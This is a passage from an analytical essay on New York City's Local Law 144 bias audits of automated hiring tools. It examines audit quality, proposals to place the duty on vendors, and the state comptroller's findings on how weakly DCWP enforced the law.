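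Some companies still announced clean results. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit, based entirely on test data, with a dashboard that showed every result in green. The auditor BABL AI awarded passes even where the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed anyone. They cite its audits of a matching tool from the vendor Eightfold as examples.

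### Compared with the Pymetrics audit

Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern, who audited Pymetrics in 2020, had the source code and a complete set of client data. Local Law 144 gives an auditor no right to either, and the published reports rarely mention what access the auditor had. The data was also better. Pymetrics told the team that more than 75% of its players answered its questions about race and sex. The company built its test group with equal proportions from each protected group, so no group was too small to measure. It also checked its models at the 50th and 70th percentiles, the cut-offs its clients typically used, so its test did not depend on the median alone.

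Besides covering combined groups, audits under Local Law 144 have the advantage that they are supposed to start from real applicants. The Northeastern auditors checked only the tests that Pymetrics ran on past players before releasing a model. They did not examine how the released models treated real applicants, although Pymetrics said that it tested this too. That treatment matters more to people looking for a job, but the published audits often can't show it because so much data is missing or pooled.

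### Moving the duty to vendors

If vendors hold the models and much of the data, the law could make them responsible for the audits. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, had testified for an earlier version of the bill that did so. He made the case again in *For fair hiring in the AI age, regulate AI vendors*, published in The Hill about six months after enforcement began. Suppose one tool recommends ten of every 100 white applicants and two of every 100 Black applicants, while a rival recommends ten and eight. An employer that could see both ratios, 0.20 and 0.80, would know which tool carried more legal risk, and vendors would have to compete on fairness. This is close to Polli's argument about the market. Making vendors responsible would also stop employers from deciding that no audit is due, and an employer has less reason to hide a vendor's bad figures than its own.

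MacCarthy didn't know why the council had moved the duty to employers, but guessed that it doubted its authority over vendors that operate in many states. Groves and colleagues give the same explanation. Few vendors are likely to be legally based in New York City, and employment law generally covers employers' decisions. MacCarthy therefore wanted Congress to act, partly because a vendor could escape a local law by refusing to sell where it applied.

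A vendor's audit would naturally combine all the vendor's customers, so it would not show what each of them does with the scores. Groves and colleagues favor dividing responsibility between vendors and the companies that use their tools. One of their interviewees proposed making each vendor publish the audits of every employer that uses its product. If those audits were separate, a reader could see that the ratio is 0.60 at both employer A and employer B, although it is 1.0 in the pooled report.

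## How the city enforced the law

Polli hoped for responsible regulation, which requires someone to act when an audit is missing or poor. Under Local Law 144, DCWP has that job. It is a consumer agency that also licenses businesses and enforces the city's rules on sick leave and work schedules. The New York State Comptroller examined how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025 as report 2024-N-6.

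The comptroller's findings here are second-hand, mainly from *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, which Timko and Schmidt wrote for DCI Consulting, and from the law firm DLA Piper. DCI is one of the busiest auditors under the law, and the comptroller's review may have covered some of its audits. Both firms sell help with compliance, so they gain when employers expect tougher enforcement, but they agree on the main findings.

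The state auditors interviewed staff at DCWP, at the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which had arranged to give DCWP technical help, and at the Commission on Human Rights, which enforces the city's anti-discrimination law. They read DCWP's procedures, made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, looked at how people file complaints online, and repeated DCWP's check of 32 companies. They also searched recent federal discrimination cases and complaints to the Federal Trade Commission for companies that might be breaking the audit law, as DCWP could have done.

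### The complaint line

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations. When the state auditors made test calls to 311 about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt add that operators often sent callers to other agencies, and told one to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. The city's system did not record most of the test calls as complaints about automated hiring tools. DCWP's records sometimes lacked information about what a complaint concerned and how it ended.

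DCWP received very few complaints in those two years, as the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) note in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, and it had not investigated why. The hotline can explain only part of this. If three out of four callers never reached DCWP, there were perhaps four times as many attempts by phone as it saw, which is still few. Most people who might have had grounds to complain probably never tried.

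Applicants would have had trouble knowing they had grounds to complain. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the department's web page on the law, invites people to report an employer that "used an AEDT" without meeting its duties. Applicants normally learn about the software from the transparency notice, so an employer that sends no notice also removes the main reason anyone would complain. Even an applicant who suspects that software was involved can't tell whether the law covers it.

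Most potential complaints can be lost before they reach DCWP. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an employer runs 1,000 applicants through an unaudited tool without telling them. If 5% guess that software scored them, and one in ten of those knows about the law and calls 311, the city gets five calls. At the rate the state auditors found, about one would reach DCWP.

Complaints work better for many of the other laws DCWP enforces. A worker can usually tell when an employer has withheld sick pay or changed a shift without warning. A rejected applicant often gets no explanation, and unlawful screening looks the same from the outside as lawful screening.

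Relying on complaints also favors employers that break more of the law. An employer that sends the notice but posts no audit gives every applicant the information needed to report it. An employer that does neither is much less likely to face a complaint.

### The 32 companies

DCWP made one check that went beyond individual complaints. It reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one instance of non-compliance. The companies' names came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results.

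Each of these corresponds to a requirement of the law or its rules. For example, an auditor with a financial stake in the vendor would not be independent, and a summary that left out the number of applicants would be incomplete. They differ from many of the weaknesses that academic researchers found in published audits. An audit can pool several employers' records, or give readers little information about how a tool treats people, and still comply.

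The 17 problems may be spread across 17 companies, just over half of the sample, or concentrated in a handful with several each. They are also only potential violations, since the state auditors could not rule on them and no tribunal had done so. Company records might show that some were not violations. Even so, 16 of the 17 would have to be false alarms for the total to match DCWP's figure of one.

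The state auditors attributed the difference partly to how DCWP did its check. The department had a formal procedure, the Enforcement Workbook, but DLA Piper reports that DCWP neither used it nor consulted the technology office when deciding whether companies had broken the law. The auditors presumed that DCWP had skipped these steps in other cases too.

Neither count is strong evidence about employers in general. Every company in the sample had published an audit, so the check could not detect the most basic violation, which is using a covered tool without any audit. These companies had also made some effort to comply. If problems were common even among them, that is a reason to look at employers that had posted nothing, but it doesn't show how many of those employers were breaking the law.

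DCWP also did not routinely check whether employers renewed their audits each year. This should be one of the easier checks, because the posted summary must include the audit's date. Gerchick and colleagues had found no later report for about half of the 2023 reports, so DCWP had specific companies to call.

### DCWP's reply

DCWP told the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and another in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, it promised clearer instructions for complaints, training across its divisions, better tracking, advice from the technology office, closer review of bias audits, and monitoring of the yearly deadline. It also agreed to use interviews, demonstrations of tools and system documents in its investigations.

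The department declined to study why it got so few complaints, or to create processes for finding violations that didn't rely on complaints. It also declined to fully investigate the potential violations the state auditors had identified, though it said it might review some.

The claim about evidence is probably true, but a lack of complaints is informative only if widespread violations would have produced complaints, and here they mostly wouldn't have. Applicants who don't know about the software have nothing to report, and most of the test callers who tried to complain couldn't get through. DCWP would have received about as few complaints whether most employers were obeying the law or ignoring it. The comptroller's findings don't prove that violations are widespread either, since the number of employers using a covered tool is still unknown.

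The argument that DCWP lacked the money and expertise to enforce a new, technical law is stronger. Vilda Vera Mayuga, then DCWP's commissioner, told the City Council in June 2025 that the department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and that the administration under which the law passed had given it no new resources to make up for this. She said DCWP had held roundtables with auditors, businesses and civil rights groups, and would continue with an "education-first approach" (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The Commission on Human Rights knows more about discrimination, but Local Law 144 only preserves its existing authority.

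A shortage of staff is a good reason for DCWP's refusal to inspect every large employer in the city, but a weaker one for its refusal to follow up 17 leads that another agency had already found, or to ask why complaints were so rare. In 2025 the whole department conducted more than 52,000 inspections and 1,230 investigations, its current commissioner, Samuel Levine, reported in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026). A few dozen inquiries under Local Law 144 would have added little to that total, although they would have needed more technical skill than most inspections do.

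The changes DCWP accepted could widen the gap in enforcement risk between employers that publish audits and those that don't. An employer that posts an audit can now expect DCWP to review its methods more closely and check its renewal date, while one that posts nothing faces little more risk than before unless someone complains. Lawyers would take this difference into account when advising clients on whether to publish.

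### Can DCWP investigate without a complaint?

According to *Null Compliance*, the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively. But Timko and Schmidt, citing the comptroller's review, report that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely used it.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) can investigate possible violations of Local Law 144 without waiting for a complaint. The law sets the fines, sends cases to a city tribunal and lets the city's lawyers ask a court to order compliance. It does not mention investigations, and nothing in it makes enforcement depend on a complaint. The investigative power comes from New York City's charter, which sets out what each city agency may do. Section 2203(f) authorizes DCWP's commissioner to investigate in response to complaints "or upon his or her own initiative", to serve subpoenas and to take testimony.

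DCWP has treated that section as applying to this law, since its *Proposed Rule Amendments* (2022) cites section 2203(f) as part of its authority to write the rules on automated hiring tools. Its check of the 32 companies also started from published research, and when it answered the comptroller, it pointed to a lack of resources, not a lack of legal power. *Null Compliance* is therefore right that the law itself contains no such power, but wrong if it means that DCWP has none.

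The subpoena power is important because it lets DCWP get facts that outsiders can't see. If a bank claimed it needed no audit because it gave a résumé score no more weight than its other criteria, DCWP could demand the bank's hiring instructions and records of who advanced, question managers, and check whether low-scoring applicants ever got through. If almost none did, the claim of equal weight would look doubtful.

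DCWP could also use this power to estimate how many employers comply. It could pick 100 large employers at random and require each to explain what hiring software it uses and how. If half of them used a covered tool, the true share among large employers would probably be between 40% and 60%. This estimate would be rough, and some employers would make their practices sound better than they are, but the city has no better figure. The survey would also give DCWP a list of employers to check for missing audits. The department declined to set up this kind of search for violations beyond complaints.

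### The record through 2026

Levine became commissioner around the start of 2026, under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. He had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and had a reputation for aggressive enforcement. DCWP has become much more active since he took over, but little of that activity has visibly involved Local Law 144.

There is no public sign of any fine, settlement or lawsuit under the law as of early December 2026, but DCWP may still have penalized someone. Timko and Schmidt describe enforcement actions during the review period as rare, not absent, and DCWP could have sent warnings or closed cases without announcing them. DCWP's *Worker Protection Data 2024* reports $669,029 in penalties that year, almost all for breaches of the sick-leave and scheduling laws. It has no line for Local Law 144 and shows zero under "Other", but the department may count cases under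 that law elsewhere.

When Levine defended his budget in May 2026, in a second *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, he listed many enforcement actions. They included $5 million from three delivery apps over minimum pay and a $1.5 million settlement with Dunkin' and Taco Bell franchisees over work schedules. None of the actions he listed was under Local Law 144. His March testimony did not mention the law either.

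DCWP has shown that it can contact a whole industry without waiting for complaints. In one week in February, it sent compliance notices to more than 270 employment agencies and carried out inspections across the city, according to DCWP (2026). Employment agencies also have duties under Local Law 144, but this campaign was about predatory practices such as charging job seekers illegal fees. DCWP could write to large employers in the same way to ask whether they use automated hiring tools and where they have posted their audits.

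The department also has less reason to cite a lack of resources than it did in 2025. The mayor's budget raised its authorized staff to 561, the most it has ever had, although only 409 people were working there in May. Its new data division helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*. That case was about pay, but staff who can analyze a delivery company's records could presumably learn to check an impact ratio.

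Levine may still turn his attention to hiring software. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), he gave a speech around the end of September setting out an AI strategy that emphasized enforcing existing laws. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, names algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to list their automated employment decision tools now. This is a prediction from lawyers who sell such advice, and firms made similar predictions after the comptroller's review. In August 2026, eight months after that review, Cunningham and Witt were still writing about what might happen if DCWP carried out the recommendations.

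DCWP does not appear to have changed the law's rules either. Its recent proposals cover hidden fees and customer-service chatbots, and the three tests for whether a hiring tool needs an audit seem to be the same as in 2023. In August 2026, DCWP still stated on its page about the law that it "will begin enforcement" on 5 July 2023.
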